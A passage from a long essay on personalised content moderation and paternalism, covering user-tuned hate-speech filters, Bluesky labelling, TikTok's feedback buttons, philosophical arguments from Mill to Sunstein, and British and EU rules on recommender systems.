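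A user's complaints about one kind of content can make the filter stricter about another, because the published rule updates every feature at once. Suppose a user has rated 50 comments, which makes r equal to 0.2, and has a tolerance of 0.6 for insults and 0.5 for violence. They flag a comment that scores 0.4 for insult and 0 for violence. Their insult tolerance falls to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, but their violence tolerance falls further, to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.40. If the comment had scored 0.8 for insult, their insult tolerance would not have changed.

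The final decision may soften such quirks, because PRISM has a language model interpret the tolerances instead of applying them mechanically. The model plays several experts, including a sociologist, a linguist and a psychologist. It receives the tolerances as numbers and in words such as "extremely sensitive", and judges whether this user would find the comment hateful.

The test used ratings by 100 people who had each judged 10 to 25 social media comments. The raters ranged from very strict to very lenient. The researchers compared the systems by F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, averaged over hateful and neutral comments.

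| System | F1 score |
|---|---|
| One filter for everybody | 61.8% |
| Personal profile, single model | 74.5% |
| PRISM | 81.5% |

The paper's claim of "up to a 32% improvement in accuracy" refers to a rise from 61.8% to 81.5%, which is 19.7 percentage points, or 32% of the starting score. Much of the gain came from the personal profile alone. The baseline was also weak. In an earlier study, BERTweet, a language model that was trained on tweets and treats all users alike, scored 80.5% on the same collection of comments. The two tests were set up differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a good general classifier might do nearly as well.

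PRISM caught 750 of the 752 comments that people considered hateful, but it also flagged 311 of the 950 they considered neutral. The paper justifies this by arguing that seeing harmful content usually hurts a person more than losing some harmless content. Some users would agree, but a filter that hides about a third of what its user finds acceptable probably doesn't serve that user's autonomy well. People who prefer the opposite trade-off would need a way to choose it.

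### Different controls in different places

Where a post appears also affects how people want to control it. In *Take the Power Back*, Luther, Heuer and colleagues (2026) asked 40 activists in Germany who had experienced hate speech what controls they would like on Instagram. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer several rounds of questions and see the group's answers between rounds.

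All 40 participants considered it important to have controls over comments in general, and 92.5% wanted them for comments on their own posts. For the home feed and the short-video tab, 87.5% considered controls important in each case. The most popular feature for comments was a choice of what happens to detected hate speech, such as removing it, blurring it or moving it to a folder for later. Participants also wanted to review and reverse the filter's decisions. Their top request for the home feed was a filter that could distinguish hate speech from replies opposing it.

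Participants were less keen on separate settings for individual posts or accounts, which some thought too complicated. Researchers asked them to imagine an ideal tool without worrying about feasibility, so the study shows what they would like rather than what they would use. Most participants were active in left-wing, LGBTQIA+ or environmental causes, and other users may have different priorities.

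Every control described so far acts on whole posts. This doesn't suit one person interviewed for *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, who was recovering from binge-eating disorder and wanted to see friends' photos without the food in them. Blocking everyone who posts photos of food would have cut off most of that person's social life.

*What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* presents DIY-MOD, a browser extension that changes the distressing part of a post and leaves the rest. Users describe in ordinary language what they want to avoid. The software can then obscure the plates in a group photo, redraw a picture as an impressionist painting, or blur or rewrite part of a text. It marks every post it has changed. In two user studies, people felt safer and more in control, and could read things they had previously avoided.

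Rewriting a post preserves more of its value than hiding it does. It could also help with a story of recovery from an eating disorder, where a reader might want the account but not the weights and calorie counts. But a bad rewrite could attribute to the author something they never wrote, an error that hiding a post can't cause. The marker shows readers that the post was changed, but not whether the rewrite is faithful.

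### Bluesky's labels

Bluesky, a social network that reported 41 million users at the end of 2025 (Bluesky, 2026), separates judging a post from deciding what to do with it. A service called a labeller attaches labels such as "rude", "intolerant" or "self-harm". Each label has a default action (hiding the post, putting a warning on it or only showing the label), and users can change many of these settings. Anybody can run a labeller (Balduf et al., 2024), so a user could rely on the judgement of a charity or a group of friends.

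A user's moderation settings can act only on posts that have been labelled. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) audited Bluesky's own labeller, which applies to everyone by default. They agreed with the labels on 83.7% of a sample of 1,000 labelled posts. But in a random sample of 1,000 posts, they found 4.5 times as many harmful posts as the labeller had. By their standard, a user who hid everything the service labelled would still see nearly four-fifths of the harmful posts.

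Labels can also arrive too late. The median delay was 7.1 seconds for pornography but 8.4 days for rudeness, which seems to need human review. Someone who chooses to hide rude replies will probably have read most of them before the label appears.

Some limits remain outside the user's control. Bluesky runs separate labellers for legal demands in certain countries, and people who connect from those countries cannot switch them off. These labellers have issued few labels so far: 31 for Turkey, 68 for Germany and 16 for Brazil.

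### Whether the usual controls work

Most people have simpler tools than these. Meta's *User Control* lists "Interested" and "Not interested" buttons for recommended posts, along with controls over accounts and time spent. TechCrunch's *Social media's next evolution* reports that TikTok's keyword filter now catches synonyms, so blocking "remodeling" also blocks "renovation".

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested TikTok's "Not interested" button with automated accounts. They had an account show interest in a topic, then made copies with the same viewing history. Each copy behaved differently for the next 200 videos, so any difference in the feeds came from the behaviour.

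In one experiment, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped every video, and 4.75% for accounts that watched the cooking videos and then marked them "Not interested". The last share was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no history. Across 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the "Not interested" button worked significantly better than skipping in ten and about as well in the other five.

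The button therefore works, at least for a bot that presses it every time. Real users are less persistent, and many may never find it, since TikTok puts it in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video. Kaplan and colleagues add that a measurable change may still be smaller than people expect when they say they are not interested.

The effect could also wear off. In a final phase, some accounts stopped objecting and began watching the topic again. The topic came back in 11 of 15 runs for accounts that had only skipped videos, compared with 5 of 15 for those that had used the button.

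If a feed goes back to showing videos that a user had rejected, whether this is a fault depends on why the user started watching them again. They may have changed their mind, in which case the feed is right to follow. But someone who asked for no more betting videos and then watched one late at night may have acted on the impulse they were trying to restrain. TikTok's button only gives the system evidence about the user's taste, which later evidence can outweigh. A person who wants to bind their future self needs a constraint that viewing cannot undo, such as X's mute filter.

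Many people steer their feeds without using official controls. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. These users often skipped posts quickly or clicked on them deliberately to train the algorithm to show what they wanted. Some clicks are therefore requests, which complicates the assumption that clicks show only impulses. Platforms cannot easily distinguish these requests from impulsive clicks, and users cannot tell whether their clicks had the intended effect.

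The best evidence on how many people use formal controls comes from *Fewer than half of social media users find content controls effective*, a survey by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. It found that 22% of users did not know about content controls and 47% knew about them but had never used them, which leaves about 31% who had. Among people who had used them, 38% said their experience improved, 44% noticed no change and 2% said it got worse, so roughly one in eight of all users said the controls improved their experience. These ratings are only impressions, and users can be pleased even with controls that do nothing.

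### The limits of consent

Setting a filter takes work, which falls most heavily on those who already face the most abuse. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* acknowledges that personal moderation can move the emotional labour of safety from the platform to the victim. PRISM needs 100 ratings to reach full confidence in a profile, so a person who wants to avoid hateful comments may first have to read many of them.

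One remedy is to share the labour. The paper suggests letting people subscribe to profiles that trusted civil society groups maintain, and De Toni and colleagues suggest that friends could pool their flags. A simulation in *Decoupled Recommender Systems* (Buhayh, McKinnie and Burke, 2025) gives this some support. When film viewers could choose between a mainstream recommender and one that specialised in Westerns, fans of Westerns did much better and other viewers did about as well as before. But the simulated viewers regularly reviewed how well their recommender suited them, which real people seldom do.

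If 69% of people have never used a content control, the platform's default is in effect the policy for at least that many. On Bluesky, too, the company's labeller covers everyone automatically, while other labellers reach only the people who seek them out. A platform cannot infer agreement from an unchanged setting, because the user may never have thought about it or may not know it exists. Whether a company turns a strict setting on or off by default, it decides what most of its users will see.

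Users who choose a setting, however carefully, can consent only for themselves. *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of personal moderation and hatred of disabled people, notes that everyone else can still see a post after one user has filtered it out. If a post contains a woman's home address, her filter hides it from her but doesn't stop other people from coming to her home. She may even be worse off, because she no longer knows about the threat. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* makes a similar point about blocking, which can stop people from keeping watch on those who harass them.

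The readers of such a post cannot consent for her either. To reduce the danger to her, the platform has to limit what other people can see, even if they want to see it.

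## When protecting users from their own choices is justified

Harm to other people can justify limits that a user never agreed to. A limit is harder to justify when an adult wants to see the extreme-fasting challenge (Post B), has set no filter against it and is the only person it could hurt. The platform could remove the post, demote it, put a warning on it or leave it alone. Philosophers and economists disagree about how much the platform may interfere.

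### What counts as paternalism

Gerald Dworkin, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, suggests that one party acts paternalistically towards another if the action meets three conditions:

- It interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
- The other person has not consented to it.
- The party acts only because it believes the action will be good for the other person.

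People who don't know a post has been demoted have neither agreed nor refused, so a silent demotion lacks consent just as a visible removal does. The condition about motive is harder to apply to a company. If a platform hides the fasting challenge solely because advertisers dislike it, it is not acting paternalistically, even though the user loses the same post. Most companies act for several reasons at once, and Dworkin wonders whether the word "only" in this condition is too strong.

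Dworkin considers interference the trickiest condition. In one of his examples, a father who distrusts a child's handling of money leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say that the father has interfered with the child's liberty. A user likewise has no claim to see any particular stranger's post, so a platform that leaves one out of its recommendations may not be interfering with anything. Leaving out a post from an account the user follows is more plausibly interference, because the user asked for that account's posts.

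Removing a post also restricts its author. Dworkin calls a measure impure paternalism if it restricts more people than it protects. A ban on making cigarettes, for example, restricts manufacturers for the sake of smokers. It differs from a ban on polluting the air because informed smokers, unlike people who breathe polluted air, have agreed to the risk. Likewise, a platform that removes the challenge to protect willing viewers cannot avoid the charge of paternalism by pointing out that the author is harming someone else.

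### Mill's harm principle

John Stuart Mill made the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). Under his harm principle, society may use power over adults against their will only to prevent harm to others. A person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Others may reason or plead with someone who is making a mistake, but may not compel them.

Mill argues that a passer-by may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man wants to cross the river, not fall into it. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks the man alone can judge whether crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn him and let him go. The fasting challenge has a 20% chance of causing harm, so it is risky but not certain to hurt someone. By Mill's standard, an adult should get a warning and then be free to watch.

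Mill makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. The last exception could cover much of what people do online. Someone who has been scrolling for two hours at night may well be too absorbed to reflect, but a platform that treated all heavy users this way would largely abandon Mill's principle.

The principle also applies more clearly to viewers than to those who profit from them. Mill thought adults should be free to gamble, but he was undecided about whether anyone should be free to keep a gambling house, because the owner has an interest in encouraging excess. A platform that earns money from each extra minute of viewing has a similar interest. An adult's right to watch the challenge therefore does not establish that the platform may promote it, and Mill's argument is little reason to put the post first.

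In *Paternalism* (1972), Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill. The utilitarian one is that adults usually know their own interests best, so interfering with them tends to do more harm than good. Dworkin points out that this supports only a presumption against paternalism, because "usually" allows for exceptions. A recommender also has records of behaviour that the officials Mill had in mind lacked, although it can easily misinterpret them.

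The other argument is that choosing for oneself is valuable whatever one chooses. This still allows paternalism that protects a person's ability to choose. Mill, for example, argued that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery. An eating disorder can take away a person's control over their eating, so a platform could make a similar argument for not showing the challenge to a user at high risk of one. The argument is weaker for the average viewer, who will probably come to no harm.

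Dworkin's test is whether rational people would agree to a restriction in advance, as a kind of insurance against their own lapses. He puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere, and he requires the least restrictive measure that will work, even if it costs more. That requirement would rule out removing content when a warning would prevent as much harm.

### Whether the choice is voluntary enough

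Joel Feinberg defends soft paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986). Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, defines this as the view that paternalism can be justified only when a person did not choose the restricted action in a substantially voluntary way. Ignorance, pressure, drugs or compulsion can make a choice less voluntary. A hard paternalist would sometimes protect people even from their own fully informed and free choices.

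Feinberg's standard requires a choice to be more voluntary when the risk is graver or harder to reverse. A sleepy user's tap may be voluntary enough for a cooking video but not for instructions on going without food for a week.

For the fasting challenge, this favours checking that the user's choice is informed and voluntary before overriding it. The platform could state the risk and ask the user to confirm, or offer to show the post the next morning. If the user still wants to see it, a soft paternalist must let them. Removing the post for everyone goes too far, because it also stops people who understand the danger. A platform might have grounds to withhold the post from someone whose behaviour strongly suggested an eating disorder, but it would need better evidence than the choice itself. Otherwise, it could call any choice it disapproved of involuntary.

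Platforms can also make their users' choices less voluntary. *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes a method that the writer Nir Eyal recommends to app developers. A trigger, such as a notification, prompts the user to act in the hope of a reward. The rewards vary unpredictably, and the user then invests something in the app that brings them back. Rubel and colleagues argue that such conditioning can create a dependency that makes people's choices less authentically their own. A company that turns these features off mainly restricts its own conduct, so it needs much less justification than one that removes a post people want.

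Feinberg's view does not justify protecting someone who knowingly chooses something terrible. Danny Scoccia argues that such protection can be justified in *In Defense of Hard Paternalism* (2008). One reason to protect people in these cases is that a voluntary choice can still be bad by the person's own standards. A viewer may start the fast knowing it is dangerous, even though they care far more about running a marathon in the spring. Dworkin distinguishes weak paternalism, which corrects the means people choose for their own ends, from strong paternalism, which corrects the ends. Stopping the runner would be weak paternalism, while stopping someone who had thought about it and valued being thin above being healthy would be strong paternalism.

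### Conly's case for coercion

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly argues that people reason so unreliably that leaving them free to choose often defeats their own goals, and that bans are then kinder than advice. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, summarises her standard as a cost-benefit test. In Conly's fuller version, a restriction must serve the person's own long-term ends, work, do more good than harm, and be the most efficient way of achieving its purpose.

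Her test is quite hard to pass in the three-post example. After subtracting expected harm, the fasting challenge is worth 0.30 to the user, the recovery story 0.35 and the recipe 0.29. If the platform removes the challenge, the user gains 0.05 on average when the story replaces it but loses 0.01 when the recipe does. Demoting the challenge would produce the same gain for this user and leave the post available to anyone who searched for it, so removal might fail the efficiency condition. But if the harm were three times as severe, the challenge would be worth 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10, and even showing nothing would be better for the average viewer.

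These calculations leave out any value in deciding for oneself. If being respected as an independent person is part of someone's well-being, as Mill thought, overriding their choice harms them in one way even when it improves their health. Conly can include that harm in the calculation, but someone who believes in a right to choose will not accept that enough health benefits can outweigh that right.

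Other opponents accept the standard but distrust whoever applies it. Sunstein describes antipaternalists who would allow paternalism if they could trust officials to be well informed and well motivated, but who think officials are often neither. A platform knows more than most governments about what people watch, but it also makes money from their viewing. It might remove diet videos that hurt few people and leave up the ones that keep people watching longest.

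### Nudges and people's own judgement

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Libertarian Paternalism* rejected the assumption that people always choose what is best for them. To help people without coercing them, their book *Nudge* (2008) recommends changing how options are presented, in ways that predictably influence behaviour but neither forbid anything nor significantly change economic incentives. For example, a cafeteria can put fruit at eye level, and an employer can enrol staff in a pension plan and let them opt out. The aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

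A warning on the fasting challenge is a nudge. Showing the post third instead of first is also a nudge, as is filtering it by default if users can easily turn the filter off. Removing the post is not a nudge, because it takes the option away. Demoting it deeply and silently is not one either, because Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to be easy to avoid.

In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, Sugden (2016) argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of "as judged by themselves". One concerns self-control. When Thaler once took a bowl of cashews away from his dinner guests, they thanked him at once because they had been trying to resist the nuts. He had helped them do what they already wanted.

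On the other reading, a nudge gives people what they *would* choose if they had complete information, full attention, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. Sugden discusses a man who eats a high-fat diet for years, believes he is eating sensibly and isn't struggling against temptation. An expert may be right that he should eat less fat, but that is the expert's judgement, so Sugden considers nudging him to do so straightforwardly paternalistic.

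The same division applies to people who watch the fasting challenge. If a user keeps opening these videos and wishes they could stop, hiding them is like taking away the cashews. If the user believes the fast is safe, the platform can correct the belief, but it cannot claim the user already wants the video gone.

In *‘Better Off, as Judged by Themselves’* (2017), Sunstein replied to Sugden that in some cases people already have clear preferences and a nudge helps them act on them, much as GPS helps a driver. In others, people have a self-control problem. But Sunstein also recognises cases in which people would be content with the results of either of two nudges, so their approval does not determine which nudge is better. This is a serious problem for feeds, since a month of running videos and a month of diet videos might each leave a viewer satisfied.

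Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, concedes much of Sugden's criticism and defends nudges on other grounds. People often form their preferences when they have to choose, so there may be no hidden "true" preference for a policy to serve. Hausman would rely on prudential rules of thumb instead. A cafeteria can display fruit prominently because fruit is healthier than chocolate mousse, health is good, and mousse has no generally important benefit that fruit lacks. He thinks such rules are too unreliable to justify coercion but can justify a nudge, because anyone who prefers the mousse can still take it.

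This works well for the fasting challenge. Going without food for long periods is dangerous for most people, and most viewers would get as much from an ordinary recipe, so a warning or a slightly lower position is easy to defend. A classifier might also give the recovery story a raised harm probability, but reading about someone's recovery has benefits that a recipe doesn't have, so Hausman's third premise fails. It would often fail for political posts too.

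### When influence is worse than open restriction

Daniel Hausman had been more critical of nudges in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), written with Brynn Welch. Collins (2018) quotes its main arguments at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*. Hausman and Welch separate freedom, which depends on the alternatives a person has, from autonomy, which they describe as control over one's own evaluations and deliberation. A nudge that exploits inertia or inattention leaves the alternatives in place but reduces that control.

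On one view, hidden influence can be worse than open coercion. A driver who resents the seat-belt law still decides to obey it. If the government flashed subliminal messages about brushing teeth during television programmes, and the messages worked, viewers would not get to decide whether to comply. Jeremy Waldron, whom Gingerich (2015) quotes, sees "an element of insult" in Sunstein's approach to nudging.

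By Hausman and Welch's standard, silently demoting the fasting challenge could threaten the user's autonomy more than removing it and telling them why, although moderators usually treat demotion as the milder action. Removal would restrict the user's freedom, but they could complain or look for the video elsewhere. Silent demotion would leave their formal freedom intact, but they would not know there was anything to object to.

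*The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life* (Danaher, 2019) uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of autonomy, which leads to a similar conclusion. Raz holds that an autonomous person needs enough rationality to plan, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Removing one fasting video hardly changes a user's range of options, because millions of other videos remain. But if the platform secretly steers what users see, they may lack independence however many videos they can choose from.

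Sunstein replies in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* (2015) that nudged people keep their agency because they remain free to choose, and that people always choose within some arrangement of options. The objection that nudges undermine agency also applies much more to some nudges than to others, and hardly at all to an open warning. Hausman and Welch themselves approve of cooling-off periods and of requiring people to make an active choice, because these counteract poor reasoning without pushing anyone towards a particular option.

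Telling users about a protective default can answer part of the objection, and it may do little to weaken the default's effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study of end-of-life care in which researchers told people that a default had been chosen because defaults usually influence decisions. The default worked as well as it had without the disclosure. If the same is true of feeds, a platform could tell users that it ranks extreme diet videos lower, let them turn this off, and still protect most of those who want it.

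### Can a ranking be paternalistic?

Protecting users through ranking seems easy to defend, because a recommender has to put some post first. Thaler and Sunstein discuss a cafeteria director who could arrange the food to benefit the customers, at random, or to make them as fat as possible. Every arrangement influences what people eat, and it would be odd to prefer either of the last two out of respect for the customers' autonomy. A chronological feed also influences what people see, because it favours accounts that post often.

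Hausman and Welch agree that shaping choices must be permissible when nobody can avoid it, but they add that deliberate shaping still "imposes the will of one agent on another". A platform has to show items in some order, but it can choose which one, so its reasons for that choice can be good or bad.

Suppose two recommenders both put a fasting challenge last in a user's feed. One does so because it predicts that the user would rather not see it, while the other predicts that the user would like to see it but puts it last for the user's own good. The feeds are identical, but only the second recommender overrides the user's judgement.

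In the penalty formula, whether the platform respects or overrides the user's judgement depends on how heavily the user would weigh the harm. Suppose this user would say that one unit of harm exactly cancels one unit of value, so λ = 1. The challenge then ranks second, just ahead of the recipe. If the platform sets λ to 2 to protect the user, the challenge drops to last, and the platform has replaced the user's judgement with its own on that one change of position.

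Whether moving the challenge down one place counts as paternalism depends on the definition. Sugden uses one by Julian Le Grand and Bill New, who call a government intervention paternalistic if it aims to correct someone's failure of judgement for that person's own good. If we extend this definition to companies, the move qualifies. Dworkin's definition also requires interference with liberty or autonomy. A user can undo a drop of one place by scrolling, so it hardly interferes, while a drop of 500 places interferes about as much as removal. A ranking can therefore be paternalistic in Dworkin's sense only if it makes it hard for users to find a post they want.

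People also open a feed partly because they don't want to choose among a billion posts. Sunstein calls a choice about whether to choose "second-order agency", and argues that respecting it is not paternalistic. This justifies a good deal of ranking, but only within what the user has delegated, and letting a platform pick posts does not give it permission to try to improve the user's habits.

### Weighing those who err against everyone else

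Most protective measures help some users and inconvenience others. Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues proposed a test for such cases in *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003). They call a policy asymmetrically paternalistic if it greatly benefits people who make mistakes and does little or no harm to people who choose well. Leaving aside its effect on companies' profits and the cost of running it, a policy passes if:

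share who err × gain to each > share who do not err × cost to each

Suppose 5% of users would make a serious mistake and a policy would save each of them 10 units of welfare. For every 100 users, the total gain is 5 × 10 = 50 units.

| Cost to each of the other 95 | Total cost | Net result | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 28.5 | +21.5 | passes |
| 0.6 | 57 | −7 | fails |

The policy breaks even when the burden it imposes is about 0.53. The result also depends on how many people are estimated to err. At a burden of 0.3, the policy would fail if the true share were below 2.9%, rather than the estimated 5%.

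For the fasting challenge, suppose 100 people want to watch it and 20 of them would be hurt, all because they misjudged the danger. Watching it would leave each of the 20 at −0.50 and each of the other 80 at 0.50. The platform could remove the challenge and show everyone the recipe instead, which is worth 0.29 to each person. The 20 would gain 0.79 each, or 15.8 in total, and the 80 would lose 0.21 each, or 16.8 in total. The losses slightly exceed the gains, so removal is not justified.

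Now suppose a warning annoys every viewer slightly, a loss of 0.02 each, and leads half of the 20 to watch the recipe instead, without putting off anyone else. The total gain is 10 × 0.79 = 7.9 and the total loss is 2, so the warning passes easily. It prevents only half as much harm as removal, but the other 80 still get the video they wanted.

These calculations assume that everyone who gets hurt made a mistake. If some of the 20 understood the risk and took it, they belong with the people who chose for themselves, and protecting them does not correct an error. A classifier's harm probability therefore does not measure the share of viewers who make a mistake. Two posts could have the same harm probability even if most viewers of one knew the danger and most viewers of the other did not.

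The inequality also allows policies that the idea behind it would rule out. Suppose a policy benefits the 5% of users who err by 1,000 units each and harms everyone else by 50 units each. Per 100 users, the benefit is 5,000 and the harm is 4,750, so the policy passes even though a harm of 50 is not small. To keep the asymmetry, a designer has to cap the harm to each of the other users as well as compare the totals. The cap gives people who choose well some of the protection that Mill wanted for everyone.

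### Evidence on self-control

The strongest evidence that people make mistakes with social media, by their own standards, is about how long they use it. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They measured time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

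In one experiment, some participants got a tool that let them set daily limits on their future app use. Nobody paid them to set limits, but they cut their use by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%. A person with perfect self-control would have no reason to set a limit, because they could stop when they wanted to. The researchers paid another group to use the apps less for three weeks. This group's use fell by almost an hour a day and was still about 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is habit-forming.

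Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This figure is a share of time, not of people, so it can't be used directly in the asymmetric test as the share of people who err. It also depends on the model, and it doesn't show which posts people regret, since harmless videos can be as hard to stop watching as fasting videos.

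Even so, the experiment is good evidence for tools that let people limit themselves. Such tools help those who struggle, have almost no downside for others, and do not override the user's judgement. Danaher used an app that blocked other apps while he wrote, and he thinks this sort of precommitment promotes autonomy. The experiment is weaker evidence for limits that a platform imposes, because it does not show which users would have refused them.

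### Collective traps

Some people use a platform mainly because everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) studied this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, using experiments with American college students. They first asked how much students would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while others kept using it. They then asked how much students would pay, or have to be paid, to give it up along with the other students at their university.

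| Average among active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit, themselves included | $28 | $10 |

It would take $59 to get the average user to leave TikTok, and economists usually treat that amount as the platform's value to the user. But much of it seems to reflect a wish to avoid being left out. About 64% of TikTok's active users and 48% of Instagram's were worse off because the platform existed.

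A person caught in such a trap may be choosing well. Their friends are on TikTok, so joining them is sensible, and a nudge to leave would make them worse off. Self-set limits can't solve the problem either, since they bind only the person who sets them.

Mill discussed a similar case in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). Suppose factory workers would all be better off if everyone worked nine hours instead of ten, but each would gain by working ten while the rest worked nine. Mill thought the workers might then need a law to put their own judgement into effect. Such a law coerces people but is not paternalistic towards those who want it.

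That argument does not cover the minority who don't want the rule. If 64% of active users would be better off without TikTok, up to 36% would lose something they value, and justifying a ban would require weighing their interests against other people's. The study also concerns whole platforms and one age group, and the students were considering a four-week break, not a permanent ban. Its results don't show that users would pay to get rid of a particular kind of post. The reasoning could still apply where posts set a standard that others feel they have to meet. For example, students might each follow extreme diet accounts because their friends do, even though they would all prefer that nobody did.

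### Britain's rules for adults and children

British law treats the fasting challenge very differently depending on the viewer's age. An early draft of the Online Safety Act 2023 would have made the largest platforms assess the risks to adults from certain kinds of legal but harmful content and state how they would treat it. Platforms could have chosen to allow such content, but critics feared that the duty would push them to remove lawful speech. The government dropped the duty in November 2022.

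The Act instead requires the largest services to give adults tools for controlling what they see. The tools must cover content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and content that is abusive or incites hatred on grounds such as race, religion or disability. They must either make users less likely to encounter the content or alert them to what it is. An adult who wants to see the fasting challenge can leave the tools off.

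Services must also ask adult users, at the earliest opportunity, whether they want to keep each tool's default setting or change it. This is close to the active choice that Hausman and Welch approve of. It also addresses a weakness of ordinary controls, since Ofcom found that most users had never tried them. But the duties have been slow to take effect. They apply only to services that Ofcom places in the top category of a register. The register was due in summer 2025, but Ofcom postponed it after a legal challenge to the rules about which services belong in it.

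Since July 2025, the Act has required services that children are likely to use to protect them, whether or not they want protection. If a service allows pornography or content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, it must use proportionate systems designed to prevent children from encountering it. In its codes of practice, Ofcom tells services whose recommenders pose a risk to filter such content out of children's feeds and to give less prominence to other harmful material, such as violent content and dangerous stunts. These services would probably have to filter out the fasting challenge. The recovery story does not promote an eating disorder, but a filter set cautiously might remove it too.

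Almost every theory of paternalism supports some difference in how children and adults are treated. Mill excluded children from his harm principle, and Feinberg would find their choices less voluntary on average. But age is a crude measure of both maturity and voluntariness. A cautious 17-year-old may understand the risks of fasting better than a 30-year-old with a history of anorexia, yet the law lets only the adult choose.

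### The European Union's rules

The EU's Digital Services Act also gives adults a choice, but over how the feed works. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one version of each recommender that is not based on profiling (using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour), such as a chronological feed.

Rubel and colleagues hold that people are not fully free if they depend on someone else's goodwill, even if that person never interferes. This is a reason to make turning off profiling a legal right, since a platform that offers the option voluntarily can withdraw it at any time. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court found that Meta had made the choice too hard to keep, because its apps returned users to the profiled feed. The court ordered Meta to make the setting last for users in the Netherlands.

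A feed without profiling may still contain the fasting challenge. It could even show more such posts to people who have always skipped them, since the system no longer learns from their behaviour. The random feed in the Indian experiment similarly showed some users more toxic posts. The right lets people escape one kind of influence, but it does not necessarily protect them from harm.

The EU has kept some protection for adults that Britain gave up. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess whether their services create systemic risks, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and take reasonable steps to reduce them, which can include changing the recommender. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Act through addictive design, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised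 recommender. The Commission was concerned about vulnerable adults as well as minors. The duty to reduce such risks restricts what a platform does to hold people's attention but leaves adults free to seek out any lawful video, so Feinberg could accept it more easily than a ban on the videos.

Platforms that minors can use must also ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them, and may not show them advertisements based on profiling. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 recommend that feeds for minors rely more on what young people say they want than on what their behaviour suggests they want. This protects minors while giving them some say in their feeds, and platforms could offer adults the same control.

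Both systems depend on identifying which users are children. To do this reliably, a platform may have to ask adults for an identity document or a face scan. Under the asymmetric test, these checks count as a burden on people who need no protection. The burden may be a moment's inconvenience for someone watching recipe videos, but it could be much greater for an adult who wants to read about recovering from an eating disorder without proving who they are.

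## Where value judgements enter the mathematics

Laws such as the Digital Services Act restrict what platforms may do but don't supply the numbers in a ranking formula. Whoever builds the formula has to decide what to measure as harm, which baseline to measure it from, how much weight to give it, how to add up gains and losses across people, and which claims no gain can outweigh. Each decision can change what a feed shows, even if everyone agrees on the facts.

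### What counts as harm

A platform can count clicks, but it has to infer harm from other evidence. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach discuss other qualities that have to be inferred, such as creditworthiness and teacher quality, which social scientists call constructs. They argue that designers should test a measure of a construct for reliability (whether repeating the measurement gives similar results) and validity (whether it captures the right thing). Validity includes whether the measure covers the whole construct and what happens once people start to use it.

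The definition of harm narrows at each step in building a classifier. Suppose a month of fasting videos sets off a relapse in someone with an eating disorder. The platform's policy covers only posts that promote eating disorders. Annotators, who see one post at a time and know nothing about the viewer, mark the posts that look like promotion. The classifier then predicts the annotators' labels. Annotators who follow the same rules often agree, so the classifier's scores may be very reliable and still miss harm that builds up over many individually acceptable posts.

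Measuring harm by user reports narrows it in a different way, to what people notice and object to. In the three-post example with λ = 1, the extreme-fasting challenge ranks second. If the platform replaced the post's 0.20 probability of harm with a 0.02 probability that a viewer would report it, the post's score would rise from 0.30 to 0.48 and it would rank first.

The baseline can matter just as much. When the recipe and the challenge had equal expected utility, measuring harm against the current ranking instead of a chronological feed reversed the choice between them.

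### How sure a classifier needs to be

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work. Their work includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses, but evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so they have to decide whether it is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

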